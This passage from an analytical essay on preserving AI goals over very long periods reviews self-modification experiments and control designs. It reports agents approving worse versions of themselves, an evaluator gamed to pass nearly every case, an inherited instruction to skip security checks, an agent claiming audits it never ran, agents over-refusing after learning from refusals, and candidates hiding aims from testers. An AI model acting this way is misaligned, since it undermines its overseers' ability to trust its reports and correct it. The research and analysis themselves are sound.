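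These changes may be hard to notice. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* warns that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. A cryptographic hash of the goal file would not reveal it, since the file itself hasn't changed.

### A false argument that fools everyone

A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* raised a similar problem that doesn't require any new physics. In the commenter's example, a civilisation has permanently adopted hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. It converts matter into whatever arrangement produces the most happiness per unit of resources. One of its AIs then finds a convincing argument that a new arrangement would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but everyone accepts it because it relies on a flaw in reasoning common throughout the civilisation. The civilisation then fills space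 with something its founders would not have counted as happiness.

In this story, the stored goal is intact and the civilisation sincerely believes it is acting on it. Tětek and colleagues would call its flaw a wrong belief, which doesn't compound. But their bound assumes that the agent predicts its observations almost correctly, and that its utility depends only on its actions and observations. A belief about which arrangements of matter feel happy could be completely wrong without any observation ever contradicting it.

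Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. Suppose the civilisation adopts a new design only if 20 reviewers all accept the argument for it, and each has a 30% chance of accepting a particular false argument. If they make mistakes independently, the argument gets through about three times in 100 billion. If the reviewers are copies of one mind, their failures are correlated because they share a way of thinking, and the argument gets through 30% of the time.

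Searching for improvements would also lead the civilisation to false arguments more often than chance would. An AI that searches millions of designs for the one that appears to produce the most happiness will tend to find designs whose output it has overestimated. The civilisation would also have a very long time in which to make mistakes. If it considered 1,000 new arguments a year and one in a million was both false and universally convincing, it would adopt a false one every 1,000 years on average.

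Finnveden broadly agreed with the commenter. Finnveden accepted that it is an open question whether a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values would reach the right answer, but suggested that it could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and AIs review each argument. Finnveden's best guess was that a competent civilisation that aimed to be correct would probably succeed, at least where there is a well-defined right answer. A civilisation strongly attached to its current views would be less likely to succeed.

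A civilisation that only wanted stability could be, in Finnveden's words, "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AIs would do narrow jobs and a few would develop technology, but none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. Finnveden said this seemed like a bad idea. A commenter doubted that it would even work, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. Forbidding philosophy might therefore mean giving up much technological development.

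The civilisation could instead fix one arrangement of matter as its goal and make as much of it as possible. This would remove the question of what counts as happiness, but the commenter thought the chosen arrangement might be flawed from the start, and that the civilisation could still accept a false argument about how to produce the most of it. For instance, it might wrongly conclude that it should give up resources in a bargain with distant civilisations it can never contact.

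The commenter also thought that the value lost by making a goal stable mattered more than whether stability was feasible. If the only reliable method sacrificed 99% of the value the universe could hold, its feasibility would be of little interest. This seems right as a criticism of permanently fixing a goal, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues mainly that doing so is possible. Finnveden's suggestion of varied reviewers is the better defence for anyone who wants the goal fulfilled as well as preserved. It relies on the reviewers having different flaws, which would be hard to check if every available mind shared a flaw.

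### Models that rewrote their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes a small-scale test of what happens when an agent repeatedly approves changes to itself. In experiments from November 2025 to May 2026, six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation.

Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared that no further change was needed. Depending on the run, the model had no assigned aim, was asked to make itself happier, or was asked to make a better version of itself and could decide what "better" meant. Each model did three runs of each type, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model hadn't stopped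 by then.

Stroganov also tested whether the adopted changes were improvements. For a sample of changes from the runs that asked for a better version, the model answered one of its own test questions once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being shown which prompt had produced each one. Its verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

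| Model | Runs that stopped by choice | Drafts rejected | New version better | Old version better | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

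The two Claude models always stopped, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o stopped only once, and one run that Stroganov let continue still hadn't stopped at version 101. In explaining version 50, GPT-4o described a "remarkable evolution", but the new prompt had the same eight sections as the old one, with some adjectives and headings replaced. In 20 comparisons spread across GPT-4o's changes, the judge never found a reliable difference.

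The GPT-5.1 result is the most relevant to goal preservation. During the runs, each version approved its successor, but in the blind test the same version preferred its own answers to its successor's by eight to three. The judge often found the newer answers wordier and less concrete. The model therefore approved changes that were worse by its own existing standard, much as an ε-optimiser does.

One likely reason is that the models relied on very little evidence. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which they explained or evaluated their changes and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. The Claude models' results are also less impressive than they look, because most of their wins came from replacing the empty prompt. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two were indistinguishable.

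Stated values changed less than wording did. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted a value that favoured deception, manipulation or power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model removed all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after an earlier version had included it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt no longer mentions helpfulness or uncertainty, though a model could easily remain helpful without being told to.

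The findings about values describe the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A model could keep the word "honesty" through 100 versions while becoming less honest, or delete it without behaving any differently. The weights also stayed fixed, so whatever values the models had learned in training remained throughout. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The study is therefore a weak test of what would happen if a model could change its weights.

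The models are also old by current standards, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other five from 2025. Three runs of each type are too few for precise rates. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper, a possible source of bias given how well the Claude models did, although the data are public.

### Measuring drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift during self-improvement. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. A program evaluated the model's latest answer and used the results to prompt it for a better one, repeating this for up to 20 cycles.

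The Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the first answer to the same task. It is a weighted average of differences in meaning (38%), in the statistical spread of answers (29%), in format (21%) and in vocabulary (12%). The danger threshold of 0.44 comes from a trial on 18 tasks.

| Tasks | Average drift index | Gain in quality | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.320 | 18.3% | 0 |
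| Mathematics | 0.330 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.354 | 3.8% | 170 |

The index rose in the first few cycles and then levelled off below the threshold. This offers limited reassurance, because reaching the threshold was one of the conditions that ended a run and there was no comparison group without the safeguards. Sahoo and colleagues report in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled on a stable answer and in another that 91.5% did, so their stability figures need caution.

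The index also doesn't measure goals. If the first answer to a mathematics problem is wrong and a later one is right, the index counts the correction as drift. A model that had acquired a different goal but still gave similar answers would get a low drift score. The 170 violations are more informative. Fabricated claims accounted for 91 of them and occurred in the area where quality improved least. Rules that a program can check, such as the requirement that code be valid, survived all 20 cycles. If this pattern holds more widely, an agent would find it easier to preserve a goal with a mechanical test than one that requires judgement.

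*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested whether coding agents would keep to a constraint in their system prompts while working through multi-step tasks. The agents broke some constraints much more readily than others. The study identifies three probable factors: how well the constraint fitted the model's values, pressure from the surroundings to break it, and how much material had accumulated in the agent's working context. The constraint stayed in the prompt, so this is another case where an agent stops acting on an instruction that it still has on record.

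*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to the autumn of 2026, describes agents that learned from records of their own past work. Nobody had attacked these agents or asked them to change their priorities, but harmless records of completed tasks made them more likely to take unsafe actions. Records of refusals made them safer but also led them to refuse too many legitimate requests.

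Another experiment in the survey let a system improve its skills and its evaluation method together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points from the evaluation, one measure of report quality began to pass almost every case, while a separate skill score rose. An agent in this position would see steady progress and have no reason to stop making changes.

Bad changes can also outlast their cause. Researchers gave the self-modifying agents from *Hyperagents* test tasks that rewarded skipping a security check on websites. The part of the system that makes modifications responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further self-improvement on clean tests.

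These experiments are very short compared with the life of a long-lasting agent. The main studies that Pu and colleagues compare ranged from two rounds of training to 100 rounds of search, and their survey lists preservation over longer sequences as an open question. Even a perfect record over 100 changes would be statistically compatible with a 3% chance of losing the goal at each change. At that rate, a goal would have about a six in 100 trillion chance of surviving 1,000 changes.

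## Guarding a goal against its own holder

An agent can't test a million changes to itself before making the first, so it needs a way to stop or undo the ones it gets wrong. Signatures and Byzantine agreement don't protect a goal from its own holder, who has the keys and controls the sites where the goal is stored. The defence must work even when the agent is able and willing to change its goal.

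*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, contains the most detailed proposals, most of which use old copies of an agent to control newer ones. Goertzel proposes building the agent so that its goal grows back after damage.

### Resetting the agent

An institution can return a digital mind to an earlier version as often as it likes. It can test one version thoroughly, store it as a reference copy and start a fresh copy for each task. When the task is over, it deletes the working copy, along with any change in that copy's values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined armies and police forces of emulated human minds in which each copy would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it.

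Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance per year of drifting away from its goal. Without resets, it has a 63% chance of drifting within 1,000 years, and once it drifts, it stays that way. With daily resets it may still drift about once in 1,000 years, but each lapse lasts less than a day. The goal is lost only if the drifted copy uses that day to disable the resets. If one in 1,000 drifted copies did this, the goal would last a million years on average. Resets work even better against drift that takes years of experience to develop, because no copy runs for that long.

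A reset also erases what the agent has learned, so an institution that constantly reset everything could not act competently. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests frequent resets only for tasks that need little memory. Agents with longer tasks would keep their memories but work under supervisors with less experience of the task. The supervisors might not understand every action, but they could block catastrophic ones.

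Restoring an agent's original goal but keeping its memories can leave much of the change in place. Tallam (2026) tested something similar in *Layered Mutability*, using an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The agent read a description of itself that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this text with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original text but kept the memories. A larger model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 under the original text, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained.

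The experiment was very small. It also had no control agent that kept the careful text throughout while serving the same users, so some of the remaining shift may have come from the users' wishes rather than the edit. Still, checking only the restored text would have missed that shift.

### Waking an original as judge

An institution that stores an original mind can wake it to rule on new cases, but its verdict may depend on how someone summarises the case. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and they could all discuss their verdicts afterwards. If the verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, the copies would probably regard this as a fault. If they couldn't agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe option, though perhaps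 not the best one. It could also train weak AI systems to recognise the argument that had caused the disagreement and keep it away from everyone else.

The institution's other agents then wouldn't need to interpret the goal themselves. Supervisors would check that each agent had roughly accurate beliefs about what the judges would decide and was motivated to act on them. This is easier than checking that the agent has absorbed a complex set of values. Consulting the judges doesn't work well over long distances, though, because a colony 100 light years away would wait 200 years for a ruling. The colony would need its own judges, whose rulings might gradually diverge from those at home. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that colonies carry a fixed procedure for settling such differences if they meet again.

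The judges depend on someone to activate them, tell them the truth and obey their verdict, and an agent that wants to change its goal might do none of these. Varied summaries protect against accidental bias, but an agent that writes all of them can leave the same fact out of each.

### Dividing write access

A stronger arrangement gives the judges a veto by having each of them hold a separate copy of the old goal. The agent may propose a new goal, but it can load that goal only after every judge has examined the proposal and replaced their own copy. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends a similar arrangement for interpretation, in which several sources settle their disagreements before anyone uses the result.

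*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes a design for present-day AI agents in which an agent can propose improvements to itself but can't write to its permissions, the program that evaluates it, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. These protected parts run under a separate administrator and, for high-risk systems, on a separate computer or behind another security barrier. The protected system also keeps a record of the last version known to be good, so that it can undo a bad change. If the evaluation is inconclusive or the log is incomplete, the change doesn't go ahead. The paper reports no working version. The design also depends on a human owner who controls the protected parts, and an interstellar probe would have no such owner.

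Shulman describes how parties that distrust each other could share control. Two states, each run by copies of a different mind, would form joint inspection teams. All the members would see the same sensor data, and each could independently warn the outside world of a violation. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide a code in them. The teams would regularly return to a saved state, so neither side would have to fear that the inspectors would use what they learned against it. Keepers of a goal could work this way too, and keepers from different lineages would be less likely to share a weakness.

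Keepers can fail too, and a weak rule for replacing them can defeat the rule for approving a new goal. Suppose all five keepers must approve a new goal, but any three can appoint a replacement keeper. Three that approve the goal can then replace the other two with keepers that also approve it. Requiring all five to agree on replacements would prevent this, but it would also let a faulty keeper block its own removal. A safer rule would let a majority reset a keeper to the reference copy but never install anything else.

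### Approval by less-altered versions

AIs that do research or engineering are hard to reset because their work depends on what they have learned. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes experimenting to find the smallest change that gives a trusted AI the skill it needs, then testing the modified AI. This AI can think about its subject for as long as necessary, but copies that have spent much less time on the subject must approve each of its insights and designs. A line of thought that slowly changed the AI's values would have had less time to affect the copies.

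The institution still has to decide which version should approve the hundredth. If the ninety-ninth does, it will probably understand the new design, but it may already have drifted. If the original approves every version, the approver can't drift, but eventually it won't understand what it is approving. Suppose a judge can reliably assess only designs up to 10% more capable than itself. After 50 steps of that size, the newest version will be about 117 times as capable as the original. Tomasik has a similar doubt in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* about asking a human to approve major decisions in a galaxy full of minds that know far more science and philosophy.

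*AGI and Lock-in* answers that each new system could be only slightly more capable than its testers, and that many testers with more computing power could work together to check each of its decisions. An institution could also avoid the problem by never improving its AI.

The testers would mostly simulate important situations and see what the candidate did. But a candidate could behave well in every simulation and badly only when it received something the testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. It could recognise the factors by multiplying them, while the testers would have no practical way to find them. The institution could supervise the candidate whenever such an input appeared, or inspect its internal workings for signs of a hidden aim.

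Testing can also change the testers, since they may have to learn whatever changed the candidate. If a few unaffected testers suspected a problem, they could raise the alarm and have the candidate and all the testers reset. Alternatively, monitors could watch only the parts of the candidate's thinking that would reveal a new goal, without seeing the argument that led to it. Such monitoring requires tools that can find a goal inside a mind. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote substantial resources to this kind of transparency could eventually achieve it.

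### Goals that grow back

The defences above are meant to make a goal what Goertzel calls stable, so that the agent's deliberate changes don't lead away from it. A goal that the agent possesses would also regrow after damage. Regrowth could protect a goal stored in memories and habits, which no error-correcting code can restore once learning has legitimately rewritten them.

Goertzel's earlier work on stability, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), gives the agent a metagoal, a goal about its own goals, which steers each self-modification back towards the intended aims. It uses the contraction mapping theorem. If every step multiplies the distance from the intended goals by at most c, and c is less than 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. When c is 0.9, less than 1% of the original deviation is left after 44 steps. *A Motivational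 Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) uses a looser condition that allows a small disturbance ε at each step. The lasting deviation is then at most ε/(1 − c), which is 10ε when c is 0.9.

Goertzel's newer theory applies the same idea to changes that happen to the agent, such as damage and forgetting. It measures how far the agent is from holding its goal securely, where zero means the goal is intact and controls behaviour. The agent possesses the goal if its normal operation keeps lowering this number and damage raises it only in proportion to how severe the damage is.

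In the planned software, each core value has its own region in a network of stored knowledge. The region contains a statement of the value, the memories it was learned from and the links through which it affects decisions. If the statement disappears but the memories survive, a repair rule derives the statement from them again. If the statement survives but loses its links to decisions, another rule restores them. The rules may run in different orders, so a program checks that every order rebuilds the same value. If two orders produce different values, the agent never had one definite value.

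Goertzel uses "gate" for the check on deliberate changes and "weave" for the memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. An agent needs both. Forgetting, decay and quiet tampering never pass through the gate, so without a weave, even an agent with a perfect gate loses its goal at a steady, calculable rate. If it has a perfect weave but no gate, it can still lose everything at once by approving a single change too large to repair.

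With both, the outcome depends on whether repair keeps up. Suppose the agent can undo 10 units of deviation between changes. If each change, together with ordinary damage, adds 9 units, the agent always returns to zero deviation. If they add 11, one unit remains each time, and after 100 changes the agent is 100 units from its goal, although no single step looked dangerous. Waiting twice as long between changes would allow 20 units of repair, so each change could be about twice as large. The gate should therefore refuse a change while the agent is still recovering from earlier damage, even if it would approve the same change when the agent is healthy. An enemy could defeat this system without touching the goal by depriving the repair process of computing resources, so Goertzel wants a guaranteed minimum for repair.

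Goertzel developed the theorems with AI agents and Anthropic's Claude, and set them out in *Goals That Grow Back*, a technical paper about Hyperon, the software behind the agents. An essay with the same title summarises the paper. The proposed experiment is to copy an agent into a sandbox, delete its stated goal and some of the supporting memories, and time the recovery. Goertzel's team had not done this when the essay appeared, and the essay describes the theory as finished and says the experiments "will be done soon". Shortly afterwards, Goertzel wrote in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that the team did not yet have the battery of cognitive tests it needed to judge changes to these agents. The theorems therefore establish what would follow if an agent's repair processes met certain conditions, but nobody has shown that any agent's processes meet them.

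Tallam's experiment suggests a further problem. The memories that the agent stored under the edited self-description kept its style decisive after the edit was gone. A weave will restore any goal it formed around, including a wrong one that the agent has held for long enough.

### Who keeps the lock

All these defences need agents to run and maintain them, and those agents must want them to work. This applies even to a chip that nobody can rewrite, because the chip will wear out, and each time agents replace it they could install a different goal.

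Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that it was useless to put wives under guard because the guards couldn't be trusted either. Plato had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. His view fits an agent that still has its original goal, since by Omohundro's argument it will usually want to protect that goal, but Juvenal's distrust fits once the agent has come to prefer a different one.

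A guard inside the agent's own mind may not notice the change. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an agent called Max Botnick that reviewed seven of its beliefs about itself. Five were inflated, but the agent caught none of them, and the problem was discovered only when a colleague of Goertzel's challenged the agent. The agent then proposed regular audits, whether or not it suspected anything. A few days later it reported that it had written much of the code for them but wasn't running it. This is an anecdote from the agent's developer, but it shows how a safeguard can exist without doing anything.

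One reply is that the agent can bind its successors while it still holds the goal. People already try to do this, and Tomasik gives marriage vows and corporate bylaws as examples. Tomasik thinks such efforts have failed to stop drift partly because humans can't copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier state of mind, both of which a digital agent could do.

Suppose the agent appoints five keepers who must all approve any new goal. Each keeper has a one-in-a-million chance per year of coming to prefer a particular new goal. This safeguard fails when all five prefer that goal at the same time.

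| Arrangement | Chance of failure in a million years | Chance of failure in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers change separately, with no resets | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Keepers change separately, with yearly resets | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹ |
| One change in 1,000 affects all five, with yearly resets | 0.1% | 63% |

Without resets, the keepers change one by one until none wants the old goal. Yearly resets prevent this unless all five change in the same year. The keepers can reset each other, so they don't need guardians above them. Even if a majority of three could take control, the risk over a billion years would be only one in 100 million. The reply therefore works very well if the keepers fail independently.

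Using several keepers fails to protect the goal if a single cause changes them all. As in the beta-factor model, adding more keepers does not prevent this. To keep the risk below 1% over a billion years, no more than one change in 100,000 could affect all the keepers together.

Independence is probably harder to achieve among keepers than among storage sites. An agent that wants a new goal can look for the argument most likely to persuade all five keepers, and they will be easier to persuade if they share a flaw in reasoning. Keepers may also approve a change to the goal because they are loyal to it. If a paperclip maker could double its expected output by merging with a rival, five loyal keepers would all vote for the merger. A quorum can stop changes that its members think are bad for the goal, but founders who wanted the goal never to change would need keepers who refused even changes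 that would advance it.

### The cost of a lock that works

A lock also stops people from correcting a mistake in the original goal. If each of five keepers has an even chance of accepting a sound correction, all five will accept it only 3% of the time. A reader of Goertzel's essay raised the same problem for goals that restore themselves. The proposed method measures how far the agent has moved from its present goal, but not whether the move was damage or an improvement. An agent might therefore treat a correction as damage and undo it. Another reader pointed out that when an agent has several values, repairing one may damage the others.

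*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) recommends separate processes for maintaining a goal and revising it, because combining them makes an agent either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled drift. Revision would begin when the agent kept violating its goal despite routine corrections, which might mean that the goal was badly specified. But an agent that had drifted would also keep violating its goal, so it could end up rewriting a good one.

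*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could block every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For founders who are unsure of their values, this seems better than a complete lock. But an agent that wants a different goal can exploit these exceptions, for example by presenting its preferred change as the result of moral reflection.

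Founders could also tighten the lock gradually as they became more confident. Tomasik expects values to drift a lot before anyone achieves goal preservation, perhaps until they are almost completely alien to people today. A lock applied late will protect whatever values exist by then. The technique works equally well for good and bad goals. Shulman notes that copies reset to a saved state could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

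The resets may be morally wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if anyone did them to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. It suggests that designers might be able to build minds that such treatment wouldn't harm. Shulman's version depends on minds that consent to deletion, perhaps because they care more about a shared cause, or because they expect to survive in their other copies. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

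Consent is weak evidence when the institution has chosen or trained the minds that give it. If the institution reset 1,000 agents every day for a million years to preserve its goal, it would delete 365 billion copies. If that goal was to protect minds, including these, the resets would violate it.

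## Which threat dominates over long periods

Redundant sites, signatures, resets and keepers all take resources, and each protects a goal against only some kinds of loss. An agent choosing between them needs to know which kind of loss is most likely. It can compare the kinds of loss by their annual hazard rates.

### One scale for every threat

Hazards from separate causes add up. If H is the sum of all the hazards over all the years in a period, the chance that the goal survives the period is

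exp(−H).

For a stored goal to have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the cumulative hazard H can be at most about 0.01, so the combined hazard rate from all threats must average less than about 10⁻¹¹ per year.

The table puts several earlier examples on this scale, along with natural disasters. The figure for natural disasters is Toby Ord's estimate, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, of about a one in 10,000 chance that they will destroy humanity or permanently collapse civilisation this century.

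| Cause of loss | Assumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit flips | Five copies of each bit, with daily repair | 10⁻¹³ |
| Separate site failures | Five sites, each failing one day in 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Approved redesigns | One every 1,000 years, each with a one-in-a-million risk | 10⁻⁹ |
| Shared site failures | One site failure in a million strikes all five sites | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
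| Natural disasters | Ord's estimate for humanity | 10⁻⁶ |
| Leaked signing key | One chance in 10,000 per year, and the thief uses the key | 10⁻⁴ |
| False arguments | 1,000 considered per year, one in a million both false and universally convincing | 10⁻³ |

Most of these assumptions are only illustrative, so better information could easily change the order of the last five rows. But the figures for bit flips and separate site failures would have to be thousands of times too low for these threats to matter as much as even the redesigns.

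When several constant hazards act together, the chance that a particular one ends the goal is its share of the total hazard. If an agent faced only the first four hazards in the table, shared site failures would end the goal 99.7% of the time. If the agent eliminated those failures, redesigns would end it more than 99.9% of the time. Reducing any hazard except the largest therefore has almost no effect on how long the goal lasts.

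### What more effort achieves

Extra sites reduce only the hazard from separate failures, as in the beta-factor model. With the table's figures, three sites lower that hazard to about the level of the hazard from shared failures, so a fourth site would halve the total and a fifth would make almost no difference.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that a cause of loss does much less harm if it reaches only some of the copies. If four of eight copies are always lost together, the eight are as safe as five independent copies. To guard against faults in the system that replaces lost copies, they suggest running several independent replacement systems and having another system repair those.

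The protection an agent needs against tampering depends on the resources its opponents commit. Byzantine agreement can fail once an intruder captures 11 of 31 sites, or 101 of 301. If each site takes separate work to capture, having ten times as many sites makes the attack take about nine times as much work, so an opponent with ten times the resources could still succeed. Random damage is much easier to guard against. If bits flipped ten times as often, errors would get past five copies 1,000 times as often, but two extra copies would more than make up for this. Adding copies also doesn't increase how often cosmic rays hit each one, whereas Sandberg and Armstrong note that a large collection of backups could become a tempting target for terrorists.

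The hazard from deliberate self-modification is the number of changes per year multiplied by the average risk per change. An agent that changes itself once every 1,000 years can meet the 99% target for a billion years only if the risk per change is below one in 100 million. With daily changes, the risk must be below about three in 100 trillion. Extra copies of the goal don't reduce the risk, because they all receive the approved change. Better judgement can reduce it, but an agent would struggle to confirm that its judgement was good enough. It would need about 300 million test changes without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 100 million.

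Opponents can also make an agent's decisions worse. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested AI coding agents and found that adversarial pressure significantly increased violations of their instructions, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 followed its instructions strictly without pressure but was vulnerable under it. The tests used small models from 2025 on short tasks, so they don't provide a useful violation rate for a long-lived agent. But they suggest that the risk per decision measured without opponents could greatly understate the risk once opponents appear.

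### Constant and falling hazards

Any constant hazard, however small, makes the eventual loss of the goal certain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a constant hazard to AI agents doing long tasks, treating each task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of a certain length has an 80% chance only on tasks about a third as long. Similarly, a goal with an even chance of lasting a billion years would have a 99% chance of lasting about 14.5 million years. To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a half-life of 69 billion years, about five times the age of the universe.

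Constant hazards also occur in nature. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds that a constant hazard fits the extinction of even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and pigs. An old species in this group is as likely to go extinct over a given period as a new one.

If a hazard falls quickly enough, its total stays finite even over unlimited time. Suppose it starts at one in a million per year and halves every thousand years. The total over all future years is

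10⁻⁶ × 1,000 / ln 2 ≈ 0.0014,

which gives the goal a 99.86% chance of lasting forever. If the hazard stayed at one in a million per year, H would reach 1,000 in a billion years and the goal would have practically no chance of surviving. The speed of the fall matters a lot. If the hazard halved only every million years, the total would be 1.4 and the chance of survival 24%. Keeping that chance at 99% would require a halving about every 7,000 years.

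A hazard can also fall forever and still make loss certain. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) discusses the observation that things that don't wear out as living bodies do, such as technologies, tend to have an expected remaining life proportional to their age. If the expected remaining life equals the age, the hazard at age L years is 2/L per year. The hazard to a goal would then fall a thousandfold between a million and a billion years, but a goal that had lasted a million years would have only a one in a million chance of lasting a billion.

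Backups can solve this problem if they fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that when the risk to one copy falls in inverse proportion to time, a single extra copy is enough to give a chance of lasting forever. The chance that both copies fail together then falls as the inverse square of time, which adds up to a finite total. Even if the risk to each copy never falls, the number of copies only needs to grow with the logarithm of time. An agent whose sites fail one day in 1,000 could add one site each time its age grew tenfold, and it would have only about a dozen after a billion years. Backups can't remove shared risks, and Sandberg and Armstrong suggest that the ultimate one may be the instability of matter itself.

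Hazards that people can study and engineer away are the most likely to decline over time. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on. New technology would also stop disturbing the institution's values once there was nothing major left to invent.

The hazard from an agent's own decisions might instead rise, because an imperfect optimiser's errors can compound. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons why a dominant AI that started with good goals might not keep them. New facts might show that the original idea of a good goal was flawed, which is more likely if the AI has transformed how people live. The AI might also replace itself with a series of more powerful successors that interpret its goals differently.

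An agent could reduce this hazard by redesigning itself less often. Suppose it waits 1,000 years before its first redesign and doubles the wait each time. It would redesign itself 19 times in a billion years, compared with a million times if it did so every 1,000 years. With a one-in-a-million risk each time, its chance of losing the goal would be about 0.002% instead of 63%. But towards the end it would wait hundreds of millions of years between redesigns, which is practical only if no rival improves faster.

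### One power, many lineages or silent colonies

*What is lock-in?* quotes definitions of lock-in by Riedel and Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Riedel's describes a world where a single AGI makes the highest-level decisions and has stable values. Finnveden's requires only that some property of the world is very likely to last for a very long time. A single power would make such stability easier, because it would remove most outside threats.

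*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AIs as it needs. It could afford to watch everyone. In 2022, eight graphics processors with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and prices should fall, according to the essay. But the institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed regions of space.

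Such an institution would also be safer from natural disasters than humanity is. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. An AI civilisation could survive this with nuclear power or stored energy. Ord's figure for humanity therefore overstates the risk to an AI civilisation, although that risk would have to be more than 100,000 times lower than his figure to meet the 99% target for a billion years. Among human or AI threats, cybersecurity is the essay's largest uncertainty, because centralised power might let a single hack cause worldwide damage. Alien civilisations are another exception, but according to the models the essay cites, the first encounter is probably billions of years away.

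The institution's own decisions would then probably be the largest hazard. *AGI and Lock-in* presents its arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, but presents the claim that AIs would stay faithful to the goal as less certain. It expresses the most confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stagnating completely. Surviving for billions of years would require leaving the planet, which would take some new technology. The essay still rates it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

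When many lineages compete, selection can eliminate a goal that most of them have preserved. Suppose 1,000 lineages start with the same goal and each has a hazard of 10⁻¹¹ per year of losing it. After a billion years, about 990 should still have the goal and about ten will have changed. If each changed lineage has a one in ten chance of displacing all the others, there is a 63% chance that one of them does. With a million lineages, the expected share that keeps the goal is still 99%, but about 10,000 lineages will have changed. Each of these would need less than a one-in-a-million chance of displacing the others to keep the risk of a takeover below 1%. In the Price equation, the 1% loss falls under the transmission term and the takeover under the selection term.

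When a lineage's goal changes, its chance of winning depends on what caused the change. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden compares random errors to cancer, which usually harms the body it grows in. Most such errors might split a civilisation into squabbling factions that a unified enemy could easily conquer, in which case competition would favour lineages that prevent them. This is a good argument about accidental changes, but it doesn't apply to a lineage that deliberately changes its goal to become a stronger competitor or a better ally.

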